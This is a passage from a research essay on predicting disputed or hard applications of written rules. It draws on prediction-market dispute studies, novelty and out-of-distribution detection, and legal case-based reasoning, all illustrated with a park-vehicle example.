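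The studies also counted different disputes. Hall and Paschal excluded challenges that UMA dismissed because someone had proposed an outcome too early, while Wen and colleagues included every event with a recorded challenge. A trader who proposes "No" while the event could still happen may provoke a challenge even if the rule is clear, and the rule's wording would not help predict that challenge.

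Other disputes are about facts. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes a market on whether a very large earthquake would occur before August. The US Geological Survey, the rule's named source, reported a large enough earthquake, and someone immediately proposed an outcome. But the agency routinely revises its measurements, sometimes within hours, so others had grounds for a challenge. Even if everyone agreed on what the rule meant, they might still have to wait for the agency to settle on a measurement.

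Facts and wording are sometimes hard to separate. In 2026, traders in one market bet on whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by May 31. The Defiant (2026), a crypto news site, reported that the company sold 32 bitcoins before the deadline but disclosed the sale on June 1. Traders twice proposed "No", and others challenged the proposal both times. The question was plainly worded and the dates were known, but the rule became doubtful because the sale came before the deadline and the announcement after it, a gap few people would have thought about beforehand.

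Wen and colleagues conclude that how clearly a rule is worded does not seem decisive, and that disputes arise mainly from outside events. Examples like the earthquake support the claim about outside events. But their test shows only that four models with little guidance could not find a useful signal in the text, so the text may still contain one.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, help decide between the explanations. They studied 529,408 Polymarket contracts with a record of disputes, using only information available when each contract was listed. Like Wen and colleagues, they counted every challenge, but they trained their model on past outcomes, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.78. Disputes can therefore be predicted even when premature ones are counted, and training seems to matter more than whether they are included.

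However, besides wording, their model used each contract's topic, its planned duration and the type of source that would settle it. Disputes affected 0.08% of contracts that relied on a certain kind of automatic price feed, and 1.64% of those about whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a particular word. A model could rank contracts fairly well from such differences without learning anything about vague language.

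### Which features of a text matter?

To isolate the effect of drafting, Mahrous and Di Pietro also matched each disputed contract with up to four undisputed ones that had the same topic, source type and listing quarter. The odds of a dispute were 23% higher for each additional school grade of reading difficulty. They were 3.8 times as high for contracts with a clause about unusual situations, such as a postponement or a tie. But among contracts with such clauses, those that covered more situations had fewer disputes. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that people add these clauses when they expect trouble. The clause would then be a sign of a risky contract, and might even reduce the risk.

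The study's features also included a flag for vague phrases such as "significant" and "credible reporting", but it is not among the patterns that held up in every check. Another part of the study shows how misleading this kind of flag can be. Among related contracts within the same event, those with vague phrases seemed to have more than 500 times as much trading. But the phrases belonged to standard text that appeared almost only in the main, most heavily traded contract of each event. In a comparison limited to contracts with the same structure, most of the effect disappeared, and the rest could easily have been chance.

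The selection effect could also make vague words appear to predict disputes. Disputed contracts are 0.31% of those with a record but account for 8.6% of the trading in that group, presumably in part because of this effect. If vague phrases are concentrated in the most popular contracts, a word list may be detecting popularity.

In Hall and Paschal's rubric, the best predictors were a vaguely defined question, an unclear statement of which person or thing counts, and the lack of an identified source. A word list is bad at finding omissions such as a missing source. For example, *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) discusses a Kalshi contract on whether a particular version of Claude would be the "top-ranked AI model" at 10 a.m. on April 30, 2026. The contract gives an exact model, date and time but does not say whose ranking decides, so a rubric that checks for a source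 would flag it.

None of this shows that better wording would prevent disputes. Hall and Paschal note that events that are hard to judge may also be hard to write rules for, which would give unclear text and disputes a common cause. The correlation can still be used to flag hard applications, but rewriting the rule might not prevent disputes. They also worry that information about some of the disputes may have influenced GPT-4.1's grades. For example, the row over Zelensky's clothes could have lowered that contract's grade regardless of its wording. They plan to test the method on contracts that haven't been settled yet.

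Changes to the rules create a similar problem. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications that the creators of Polymarket contracts added after the original text, most of them before anyone had proposed an outcome. Some may have been added because traders were already arguing, so a score based on the final text could seem to have predicted a dispute that had partly begun.

### What happens when disputes are rare

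Half of the events in the test by Wen and colleagues were disputed, compared with only 558 of 140,582 (about 0.4%) in their full collection. In the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 186 of the 549 disputed events (33.9%) and 109 of the 549 undisputed ones (19.9%). We can estimate how it would do on the full collection by assuming that these two rates stay the same.

| | Disputed | Undisputed | Total |
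|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 189 | 27,801 | 27,990 |
| Not flagged | 369 | 112,223 | 112,592 |
| Total | 558 | 140,024 | 140,582 |

The model would flag about 20% of all events and miss about two thirds of the disputes. A reviewer would have to check roughly 148 flagged events to find one dispute, compared with 252 events chosen at random.

The real dispute rate may be higher than the recorded one, because Mahrous and Di Pietro found that many older contracts have no record that would show a dispute. But even if 2% of events were disputed, five times the recorded rate, the flag's precision would be only about 3%.

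Trained models do better, but the rarity of disputes limits them too. Mahrous and Di Pietro report that their model's riskiest 5% of contracts include 27.4% of the disputes. That is a much more efficient use of a reviewer's time than flagging 20% of events to catch 34% of disputes. But only about 1.7% of these contracts were disputed, so a reviewer would still look at about 59 of them for each dispute. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend using the scores to decide where people should look, not to accept or reject contracts automatically.

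Hall and Paschal grade contracts on a scale like the one used for bonds. Contracts with the worst grade, CCC, ended in disputes 3.4 times as often as those with an A. If the same ratio held across the full collection, the A contracts would be safer than average, so their dispute rate would be below 0.4%, and the CCC rate would be below about 1.4%. A bad grade is a reason to read the contract again, but most contracts with bad grades will not end in disputes.

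### Settling a dispute is a different task

Wen and colleagues also tested whether language models could settle disputes that had already begun. They took 259 disputed markets with a final outcome and let five models search the web for information published before the decision. They ran each model three times per market and took the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1's answers matched the official outcome in 232 cases (89.58%), and the weakest model's matched in 71.43%.

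The models that settled disputes had facts that the forecasting models lacked, so comparing the two does not show that models understand these rules well but are bad at noticing which are unclear. When the suit market opened in May, a forecaster had only the rule. By the time of the decision, there were photographs of Zelensky at the summit and a large public argument about them.

The high agreement is also weak evidence of whether the applications were hard. A model could correctly predict that the token holders would vote "No" on the suit even if competent people could defend "Yes". Some of the 259 disputes may have been easy to settle because they concerned premature proposals. Wen and colleagues do not report how often a fixed answer of "No" would have matched the outcome, so it is hard to judge how impressive 89.58% is.

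### One score for every case

A score for a rule's text is the same for every case under the rule, so even a perfect score can't show which of those cases will be disputed. Most laws and policies have this problem because they apply to many cases. It is easy to miss in prediction markets, because each contract normally applies to one event and a score for the contract is also a score for its only application.

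The park rule has the same text for a car and a skateboard, so any score based on that text alone is the same for both. Among applications of the park rule, every pair of a hard and a settled one is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5. With such a score, an operator can only flag all the applications or none. If 100 of 1,000 are hard, flagging all 1,000 gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, which is the base rate.

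A DELTA score has this limit too, although it starts from judgments about individual cases. If a panel divides evenly on two of a rule's 20 cases and agrees completely on the other 18, the rule scores 0.10. A rule on which about one rater in 40 dissents in every case, perhaps through carelessness, would also score about 0.10, even though the first rule has two hard applications and the second may have none. Disagreement scores for the separate cases would show the difference, but obtaining them means putting every new case to the panel.

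Text scores can still be useful for comparing rules. Suppose a town has the park rule and a second rule that visitors must behave reasonably, and each applies to 1,000 cases. The park rule has 100 hard applications and the second rule has 300. A score that correctly ranks the second rule as riskier has an AUROC of 0.66 over all 2,000 applications. Flagging every application of the second rule catches 300 of the 400 hard ones, with a precision of 30%, but misses every hard application of the park rule, including the skateboard.

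## Does the novelty of a case mark it as hard?

A score for the case, unlike a score for the rule's text, can separate the skateboard from the car. Novelty is the natural thing to measure, because open texture concerns cases that nobody foresaw. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), a study of automated moderation on Reddit, describes the rules there as deliberately vague, to leave human moderators room for judgment in novel or unexpected situations.

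Using novelty as a flag assumes that a program can recognise a new kind of case, and that people disagree more about new cases than about familiar ones. Researchers have tested the first assumption many times, mostly on images, and the second hardly at all.

### How a program measures novelty

Most novelty scores start with a classifier, a program that has learned from past cases to sort new ones into classes such as "banned" and "permitted". A classifier that is a neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, often hundreds, before it produces a verdict. We can picture this list, the network's internal representation of the case, as a point in space, with the banned cases forming one cloud and the permitted cases another.

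Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, give a simple procedure:

1. Train the classifier and record the representation *z* of every past case.
2. For each class, compute the average representation μ, the covariance *S* (how far the cloud spreads in each direction) and the share π of past cases that belong to the class.
3. Compute the density at the new case, which is high where past cases are common. With two classes and *N* for the bell-shaped normal density, it is *q*(*z*) = π₁*N*(*z*; μ₁, *S*₁) + π₂*N*(*z*; μ₂, *S*₂).
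4. Flag the new case if its density is lower than that of nearly all past cases, for example 99% of them.

A closely related score is the Mahalanobis distance, which *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) includes among its uncertainty measures for text classifiers. It measures how far a case lies from the centre of a cloud, relative to how widely the cloud spreads in that direction:

*d*² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*z* − μ).

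The program computes this for each class and keeps the smallest result. (Another approach measures the distance to individual decided cases.)

Suppose each representation has only two numbers. The banned cases centre on (6, 5) and the permitted ones on (1, 1). In both clouds the standard deviation is 1 for the first number and 2 for the second, and the two numbers are uncorrelated. A delivery robot at (10, 5) has a squared distance of 16 from the banned centre and 85 from the permitted one, so its score is 16. A skateboard at (3.5, 3) has a squared distance of 7.25 from both. If the clouds are bell-shaped, 99% of past cases lie within a squared distance of about 9.2 from their own centre. With that threshold, the program flags the robot but not the skateboard.

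A score based on the classifier's confidence would do the opposite, flagging the skateboard and not the robot. The skateboard is equally far from both centres, so the classifier gives it a 50% chance of being banned. The robot is so much closer to the banned cases than to the allowed ones that the classifier gives it a nearly 100% chance, even though it resembles no past case.

*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that a classifier may predict 50% because the classes overlap or because it has seen too little data. Similarly, the forecast is 50% both for a coin that has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses and for a coin that nobody has tossed. Researchers call uncertainty from overlapping classes *aleatoric* and uncertainty from missing data *epistemic*. Only aleatoric uncertainty corresponds to a hard application, and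 only if the overlap comes from real disagreement.

### Familiar or novel, settled or hard

A case can be novel, hard, both or neither. This table shows invented counts for the four combinations in a park that has applied its rule 1,000 times.

| | Settled | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Family car (850) | Skateboard (60) |
| Novel | New model of car (50) | Delivery robot (40) |

A novelty flag correctly marks the delivery robot as hard and leaves the family car unmarked. But it wrongly marks the new model of car, which nobody has seen before but everyone would exclude. It also misses the skateboard, which visitors have been arguing about for years.

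If the program recognised novelty perfectly, it would flag 90 applications, of which 40 are hard. Its precision would be 44%, much better than the base rate of 10%. But its recall would be only 40%, and its AUROC for hardness 0.67. A better novelty detector could not improve these numbers, because the 60 hard applications it misses are not novel.

A real detector does worse. Suppose it flags 60% of novel cases and 10% of familiar ones, and these rates are the same for hard and settled cases. It then flags 145 applications, 30 of them hard, so its precision falls to 21% and its recall to 30%.

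The table also does not specify for whom a case is novel. Open texture depends on what the people who use a word have met before, while a novelty score depends on a program's training data. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) gives examples from online comment moderation: comments may contain new words or misspellings that the classifier's training data lacked, and raters may understand a comment or the guidelines differently. A misspelt insult can be new to the program but plain to every moderator. Conversely, a program may have been trained on another town's records of thousands of delivery robots before the first one enters this park.

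### Blurred digits and pictures of clothes

Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether a program could tell ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. They used an image-generating network to blend pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, into shapes that could plausibly be either digit. Other networks supplied several labels for each blend. The resulting dataset, Ambiguous-MNIST, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The researchers trained classifiers on an equal mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits, then ran the classifiers on pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST.

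In the network built for the method, density separated the clothes from the digits with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.83 for the entropy of the classifier's prediction. Entropy was high for the most ambiguous digits, as intended, but ranged from low to high for clothes. Density did not separate ambiguous digits from clear ones, because both were common in training.

The two scores therefore serve different purposes, and a program can use them in sequence. Mukhoti and colleagues check density first. If it is low, the program labels the input unfamiliar and stops, because they consider the entropy of an unfamiliar input meaningless. If density is high, the program uses entropy to decide whether the input is ambiguous. In the park, this procedure could find both the skateboard and the robot. But it would label both the robot and the new model of car "unfamiliar", and a person would have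 to work out which of them is hard.

The near-perfect result for density depended on a network constrained to keep different inputs apart in its internal representation. With two ordinary networks, the AUROC for density fell to 0.71 and 0.89. The result also came from distinguishing clothes from digits, which are very unlike each other. With a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested on photographs selected to fool classifiers, density had an AUROC of only 0.59.

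The ambiguity in this experiment was also artificial, because the competing labels came from networks rather than people. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, used real disagreement from a large set of photographs of faces, each labeled for emotion by ten people. They trained five networks and computed two scores for each face. The ambiguity score is the average entropy of the five predictions. The unfamiliarity score is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the ambiguity score, and it rises when the networks' predictions differ.

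For example, suppose two networks each predict "happy" or "sad". If both give even odds, the averaged prediction and each network's prediction have an entropy of 1, so the unfamiliarity score is 0. If one gives all its probability to "happy" and the other to "sad", the averaged prediction still has an entropy of 1, but each network's prediction has an entropy of 0, so the unfamiliarity score is 1.

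The ambiguity score had a correlation of 0.66 with human disagreement. The unfamiliarity score was not meant to track disagreement, but its correlation was nearly as high, at 0.59. It was less good at its intended purpose. When the researchers damaged the images with blur, noise and similar effects, it separated damaged from undamaged ones with an AUROC of only about 0.70, even at the highest level of damage.

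This overlap partly helps in finding hard applications, because a score meant for unfamiliar cases may also pick up some familiar disputes. However, Inoshita and Ueno measured contradictions between networks, not density, so their result doesn't show that a score based only on density would do the same. *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that observations alone cannot determine how to divide uncertainty into the two kinds, so any such division relies on further assumptions.

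### Do the detectors find what is new?

Novelty scores belong to out-of-distribution detection, a field that tries to recognise inputs from a different source than the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual methods do not address this problem. Methods that use a network's representation measure whether an input lies far from past inputs in that representation. Methods that use confidence measure whether the network is unsure which of its known labels to assign. An input from a new source can lie close to past inputs and still receive a confident label.

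One experiment trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The training hadn't required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its representations of the two overlapped almost entirely. A classifier trained on the park's records might have the same trouble with a delivery robot. If size and noise were enough to sort all past cases, the classifier didn't need to represent whether anyone is in control of the machine, and it may represent the robot much as it represents prams.

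Choosing better features would help, but that requires knowing in advance what the new cases will be like. Li and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis method by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the parts of the representation that best separated the new images from the old, but the parts that worked for one set of new images made the method worse on others. Similarly, adding an "anything else" class during training worked only for new things that resembled the examples in that class.

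They also found problems with confidence scores. Many ImageNet photographs show several things, so more than one label is correct. Confidence scores separated these from photographs of unfamiliar things with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This is a serious failure for detecting new sources of data, but it matters less for finding hard applications, because a reviewer may want to see both the skateboard and the robot and can tell them apart at a glance. Unfamiliar inputs that receive a confident answer are a greater danger. Across 14 image models, an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed confidence thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

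The same thing happened with text. Li and colleagues took a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and gave it sentence pairs from two other collections. At the same 95% threshold, the confidence scores classed more than nine in ten of the new pairs as familiar. One collection poses the same task with different sentences, so treating its pairs as familiar may be reasonable. The other uses questions and possible answers, which the model's three labels were not designed for.

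The criticism is strongest for classifiers with narrow training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger models trained on more varied data learn more features and generally do better, but even the largest model they tested could not separate all the new images from the old.

### Novelty scores on written rules

We found no test that compares a novelty score with disagreement over a written rule. The closest work, *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), uses novelty to find violations. It treats conversations that comply with an organisation's policy as the familiar cases and violations as departures from them.

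The method has a language model write short compliant and violating replies for each rule, then records the internal representations of a second model as it reads them. It rescales the representations of the compliant replies so that they vary equally in every direction, keeps the 15 directions in which they originally varied most, and measures how far a new conversation lies from their centre. It uses a small set of labelled examples to set the threshold for this distance.

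On DynaBench, a collection of conversations labelled as compliant or violating, the best version reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 86.0% at finding violations. GPT-4o-mini, which read the policy and judged each conversation directly, reached 70.1%. Distance in a language model's representation can therefore contain a lot of information about a written policy.

But the information is about the verdict, not the difficulty of reaching it. In a park version of the test, the permitted cases would form the familiar cloud, and a family car speeding across the lawn would lie far outside it. The program would correctly report a violation, even though the case is settled. A hard case, such as a skateboard, might lie close to the threshold, but so might a settled case that the model represents badly. The method wrongly flagged 41% of compliant conversations in the category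 for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, compared with 14% to 17% in the five largest categories. Disagreement about the rules could be one cause, but each conversation has a single official label, so the data cannot show whether it is.

*When Rules Fall Short* (2026) measures novelty against the rule instead of against past cases. On a short-video platform, an AI agent filters out normal videos, compares the rest with the definitions in the platform's policy, and keeps those that no definition covers. This is closer to open texture, since it looks for cases the rule does not cover. It still does not measure disagreement, because moderators may all agree that a new kind of video is unacceptable and may disagree about one that a definition appears to cover.

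### Using novelty together with ambiguity

Several recent methods use both a novelty score and an ambiguity score. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) ranks inputs by how likely a network is to get them wrong. It uses both scores because an ambiguity score alone misses inputs for which one class easily beats its rivals but has few examples nearby, such as the robot in the numerical example. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) merges the two kinds of score into one number to decide when a program should decline to answer.

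Separate scores for novelty and ambiguity are more useful to a reviewer than a merged score. Inoshita and Ueno used separate scores to reject unfamiliar images and to report familiar but ambiguous faces along with their ambiguity. When both methods rejected the same share of unfamiliar images, the two-score method kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous faces as a single score. A park office could likewise send a novel case to someone who can say whether it raises a new question, and a familiar but ambiguous case to someone who knows the existing disagreement.

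Novelty is most useful soon after a new kind of case appears, before there are verdicts that could show a program that people disagree about it. It becomes less useful as examples accumulate. Mukhoti and colleagues trained their network on larger and larger parts of the mixed digit collection. Density at the test images rose, while the entropy of the predictions stayed about the same, because more examples make an ambiguous digit more familiar but no less ambiguous. If delivery robots cross the park every day and the office retrains its program on the records, the novelty flag will stop marking the robots within months, even if people still disagree about what the rule requires.

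## Does distance from settled cases mark the hard ones?

A novelty score measures how unusual a case is, but an unusual feature can make a case easier to decide. A lorry with a broken silencer may be louder than any vehicle in the park office's records, but it is even more clearly banned than an ordinary car. To use distance from settled cases as a sign of hardness, a program needs information about which differences matter and which verdict each favours. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have worked on this problem since the 1980s.

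### Gardner's program for contract questions

*The Design of a Legal Analysis Program* (Gardner, 1983) described a program that separates questions it has enough information to resolve from questions that competent lawyers could argue either way. Gardner developed it further in a Stanford dissertation and a 1987 book. The program analysed exam questions about how an offer and an acceptance create a contract. According to *Critical note*, Susskind's review of the book, Gardner called a case hard when experts genuinely disagree over the legal position, which is close to the definition of a hard application.

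The book's running example concerns a carload of salt. On July 1 a buyer telegraphed a seller that it had customers for salt and needed a carload immediately. It asked, "Will you supply carload at $2.40 per cwt [hundredweight]?" On July 12 the seller wired back that it accepted the buyer's offer, with cash due on delivery. The next day the buyer mailed a purchase order with a printed term on the back allowing 30 days for payment. Then somebody else offered the buyer salt at $2.30, and the buyer wired the seller to ignore the order. The wire arrived that day and the purchase order the day after. A student has to say whether the two sides have a contract.

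The program takes the messages in order and moves between four legal states, such as "no legal relations" and "offer pending". Each move depends on a rule with several conditions. For each condition, the program sorts the question into easy or hard roughly as follows:

1. If competing rules give different answers, the question is hard.
2. If the rules agree on an answer, the program looks for a stored example that contradicts it. If it finds one, the question is hard and the program keeps both answers. Otherwise the question is easy.
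3. If no rule defines a term in the condition, the rules have "run out", and the program compares the facts with stored examples of what the term does and does not cover.
4. If the facts match examples of only one answer, the question is easy and the program adopts that answer.
5. If the facts match examples of both answers, or no example at all, the question is hard.

*AI and Law*, a history of the field by Rissland, Ashley and Loui, explains that these examples were typical patterns of facts, not actual court decisions. According to Gordon's *An Abductive Theory of Legal Issues* (1990), a case also had to match an example exactly. The program's measure of distance was therefore very strict, since a case either matched a settled example or did not.

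Greenspun's *Computer-Aided Law?* follows the program through the first telegram. A rule with nine conditions determines whether the telegram is an offer. The program found eight ways of fitting the facts to the rule, and only one produced an offer. Some failures were trivial, such as treating the remark about having customers as the offer. Two were worth a lawyer's attention: the terms might not be certain enough, or the buyer might not have seemed ready to be bound. The program merged the failures and kept two possibilities, an offer and no offer. By the last message it had nine possible outcomes. A flag needs less work than this, because one open condition is enough to mark the telegram for a lawyer.

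Gordon, one of the reviewers, suspected that the program flagged too much, because it judged each condition separately and might flag one that made no difference to the result. For example, it doesn't matter whether the first telegram was an offer if the buyer's last wire would have prevented a contract anyway. He preferred to call a case clear when all known interpretations of the law lead to the same result. That definition avoids unnecessary flags, but it again requires listing the interpretations. Gordon had not programmed it, and he expected that recognising clear cases would be intractable, or even impossible to guarantee, depending on the logic used.

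Susskind doubted that the method would work in larger areas of law. He found the legal theory thin because the book did not discuss philosophers such as Jeremy Bentham and Joseph Raz, who had challenged some of its assumptions. He also objected that users had to enter the facts in a formal language. Greenspun calls translating the telegrams "an agonizing hand process". The translation may also settle part of the question in advance, because somebody has to decide how to represent "Will you supply" before the program can test whether it is an offer. None of these reviewers reports a test against a panel of lawyers, so the program's recall and precision remain unclear.

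### When a precedent forces a verdict

The philosopher John Horty later proposed a much simpler test, which describes each case as a set of *factors*, or facts that favour one side. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that Horty's "result model" captures *a fortiori* reasoning, in which a case must get the same verdict as a precedent if it supports that verdict at least as strongly.

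Suppose a precedent *P* has verdict *v*. Write *P*⁺ for its factors that favour *v* and *P*⁻ for those that oppose it, and do the same for a new case *N*. The precedent forces verdict *v* in the new case when

*P*⁺ ⊆ *N*⁺ and *N*⁻ ⊆ *P*⁻.

As stated in *When Precedents Clash* (2024), the test requires the new case to have every factor that supported the verdict in the precedent and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked.

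Imagine that the park office uses four factors. "Motorised", "heavy" and "noisy" favour a ban, and "emergency" favours permission. The office has decided one case, in which it banned a car that was motorised and heavy and had nothing in its favour. Three new cases arrive:

- A noisy lorry is motorised, heavy and noisy. It has both of the car's factors and nothing in its favour, so the precedent forces a ban.
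- An ambulance answering a call is motorised and heavy, but "emergency" counts in its favour. The car had no such factor, so the precedent does not force a ban. No precedent forces permission either, so the test flags the ambulance.
- A bicycle has none of the four factors. The case for banning it is weaker than the case for banning the car, so the test flags it too.

For each new case, a program needs only one pass over the precedents. With 10,000 precedents and 26 factors, that takes at most 260,000 yes-or-no comparisons, and nobody has to list the possible meanings of "vehicle".

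However, the test detects a lack of precedent, not disagreement. Almost everyone would let the ambulance in, so flagging it is probably a false alarm. The test can also miss a disputed case. Fuller's memorial truck is plainly a vehicle by the wording of the rule, but arguably not by its purpose. It is motorised and heavy, and it matches the car on all four factors, so the test forces a ban and treats the truck as settled. If the office adds the factor "display only", the test flags the truck. But this works only if somebody thought of that difference when choosing the factors, and open texture concerns differences that nobody thought of.

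Somebody must also decide which side each factor favours, which takes some interpretation of the rule. "Display only" favours permission if the ban is meant to keep traffic away from pedestrians, but counts against it if the ban is meant to protect the view, because a truck that stays forever is then worse than a car that drives through. Horty's test therefore still requires interpretation, but it moves some of it from the individual cases to the choice of factors, which the office can make once for each rule.

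### Conflicting precedents and missing facts

Precedents can also force two opposite verdicts in the same case. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which a defendant wins with a weaker case than an earlier defendant who lost. One precedent then requires a verdict for the plaintiff in a third case, while the other requires a verdict for the defendant.

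Such conflicts can affect many other cases. Suppose a careless clerk lets in a noisy lorry that had nothing in its favour. If a lorry with three factors against it may enter, then so may a car with only two of them. But the office's original decision still requires the car to be banned. A program that flags every case with conflicting precedents would now flag every ordinary car because of one mistake. *When Precedents Clash* adds courts to the model and lets a court overrule its own decisions. If the town council had banned the original car and outranked the clerk, the program could ignore the clerk's decision.

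Missing facts are another reason why the precedents may not give an answer. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*, study how a program can help a person decide a case before all the facts are known. A case is *stable* if no further information about it could change what the precedents require. If it is not stable, their method looks for the information that would make it so. Suppose a lorry stands at the gate and nobody knows whether it is answering an emergency. The precedent forces a ban if it is not, and forces nothing if it is. The program should tell the gatekeeper to ask the driver, and flag the lorry only if the answer is yes. (*Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* extends the approach to precedents whose own facts are incomplete.)

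Unlike most of the signals in earlier sections, this distinguishes missing information from hardness. A low confidence score, for instance, does not show whether a phone call to check the facts would resolve the doubt.

### Seven degrees of hardness

Horty's test gives a yes-or-no flag. Zheng, Grossi and Verheij (2021), in *Hardness of Case-Based Decisions*, propose a formal theory that ranks questions from easiest to hardest. It considers how well past cases support each of two opposite answers, and gives each answer one of four labels:

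- *Conclusive* (3): there are past cases of this kind, and all of them gave this answer.
- *Presumptive* (2): some past cases did not give this answer, but one that did ranks at least as high as any other case of this kind.
- *Coherent* (1): some past case gave this answer, but a higher-ranking case did not.
- *Incoherent* (0): no past case gave this answer.

The numbers here only show the order of the labels. A question is easier when the labels of its two answers are further apart. If two questions have the same gap, the one with the stronger labels is easier. Zheng and colleagues prove that only seven pairs of labels are possible. The table applies these pairs to whether the park rule bans skateboards, assuming the council's decisions outrank those of clerks.

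| Labels for the two answers | Gap | What the records might show |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive, incoherent (easiest) | 3 | Every past decision banned skateboards |
| Presumptive, incoherent | 2 | The council banned them; a clerk considered them but left the question open |
| Presumptive, coherent | 1 | The council banned them; a clerk allowed them |
| Coherent, incoherent | 1 | The council left the question open; a clerk banned them |
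| Presumptive, presumptive | 0 | The council has decided both ways |
| Coherent, coherent | 0 | The council left the question open; clerks decided both ways |
| Incoherent, incoherent (hardest) | 0 | Nobody has ever decided |

Parts of this order are questionable if the aim is to predict disagreement. The theory ranks a question as easier when the council has banned something and a clerk has decided the opposite than when a clerk has banned it and nobody has contradicted the ban. But a contrary decision is direct evidence of disagreement. The theory also ranks questions with no precedents as the hardest. On the day a park opens, those would include whether an ordinary car may drive across the lawn.

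Zheng and colleagues illustrate the theory with New York cases about accidents outside the state. The question is whether the court should follow the territorial rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In their example, the New York decisions on negligence all followed this rule until 1959, so the question was of the easiest type. In 1961, *Kilberg v. Northeast Airlines* made an exception for damages. Both answers then became presumptive under the theory, because the decisions rank equally and their number doesn't matter. The question is as hard with three decisions for the territorial rule and one against it as with one on each side. In 1963 the landmark case *Babcock v. Jackson* adopted a different rule, and the question became easier again, though not as easy as it was before *Kilberg*.

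The theory follows these changes sensibly, but it would not have given a warning in time. Just before *Kilberg*, every relevant decision supported the territorial rule, so the question still counted as one of the easiest. One reason is that the model records whether a case is about negligence or a contract, but not what kind of defendant is involved. *Kilberg* concerned an airline, while the earlier negligence cases concerned drivers and a travel guide. If the model had included that difference, *Kilberg* would have had no close precedent and would have looked hard. Horty's test has the same weakness on the memorial truck.

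Zheng and colleagues derive their order from logical definitions and illustrate it with examples. They do not compare it with how often judges or other people disagree, so it is a reasonable but untested proposal for ranking questions.

### Distance between texts

A program can avoid hand-picked factors by comparing descriptions of whole cases. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts about similar things usually get similar lists. A common measure of the distance between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine distance,

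*d* = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as the directions diverge. A program could flag a new case if its nearest settled case is far away. It could also flag a case that is about as close to a banned case as to a permitted one.

Suppose a skateboard is 0.35 from the nearest banned case, a moped, and 0.33 from the nearest permitted one, a child's scooter. The gap is only 0.02, so the program flags the skateboard. The memorial truck is 0.20 from a banned delivery truck and 0.55 from a permitted statue, so the program treats it as settled. These distances are invented, but they show how a measure of resemblance can miss a dispute about a rule's purpose.

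Embeddings do have an advantage over factors here. If the description of the truck mentions a pedestal and a war memorial, those words affect the embedding even though nobody listed "display only" as a factor. They might move the truck far enough from ordinary trucks for the program to flag it. But the truck's colour, the day of the week and the writing style of the clerk who described it can also affect the embedding, and the program doesn't separate these from details that matter to the park rule, such as the memorial.

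Embedding distance also doesn't show which verdict a difference favours. *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law* (Nouwens, Borg and Prakken, 2024) draws a similar contrast in a study of fitness to drive. Standard case-based reasoning compares features such as eyesight numerically and suggests the verdict of the most similar past case. The legal models also take into account which verdict a feature favours. Suppose the licensing office has refused a driver with poor eyesight, and two new applicants are identical to that driver except that one sees slightly better and the other slightly worse. Both are equally far from the precedent, but it requires a refusal only for the applicant with worse eyesight and leaves the other case open.

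Apparently no one has published a test of whether embedding distance to settled cases predicts disagreement over a written rule. The closest evidence is mixed. The distance measure that Rachmil and colleagues used worked well on written policies, but it predicted verdicts rather than disputes. A general-purpose embedding could also blur a difference that matters to a particular rule, as the network that Li and colleagues tested did with dogs and cats.

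The test would not be difficult to run, because researchers could reuse the panel judgments that Dong and colleagues collected on university speech policies. For each policy, they could treat the cases with near-unanimous verdicts as settled, measure how far each remaining case lies from them, and check whether greater distance goes with greater disagreement. They would also need to hold out some settled cases and score them the same way, since computing an AUROC requires both settled and unsettled cases. Thirty raters per case would give only a rough measure of disagreement, but that would be better than the present lack of evidence.

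### Choosing the factors

For the methods that use factors, the results depend heavily on how many there are. HYPO, legal scholar and computer scientist Kevin Ashley's program for constructing arguments about trade secrets, compared cases along 13 dimensions. Greenspun reports that Ashley chose the dimensions by hand and used them to describe 30 precedents. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) discusses a set of 26 factors. Each factor is either present or absent, so a case can be described in 2²⁶, or about 67 million, ways. It is then far too easy to avoid following a precedent by pointing to a factor that distinguishes the new case.

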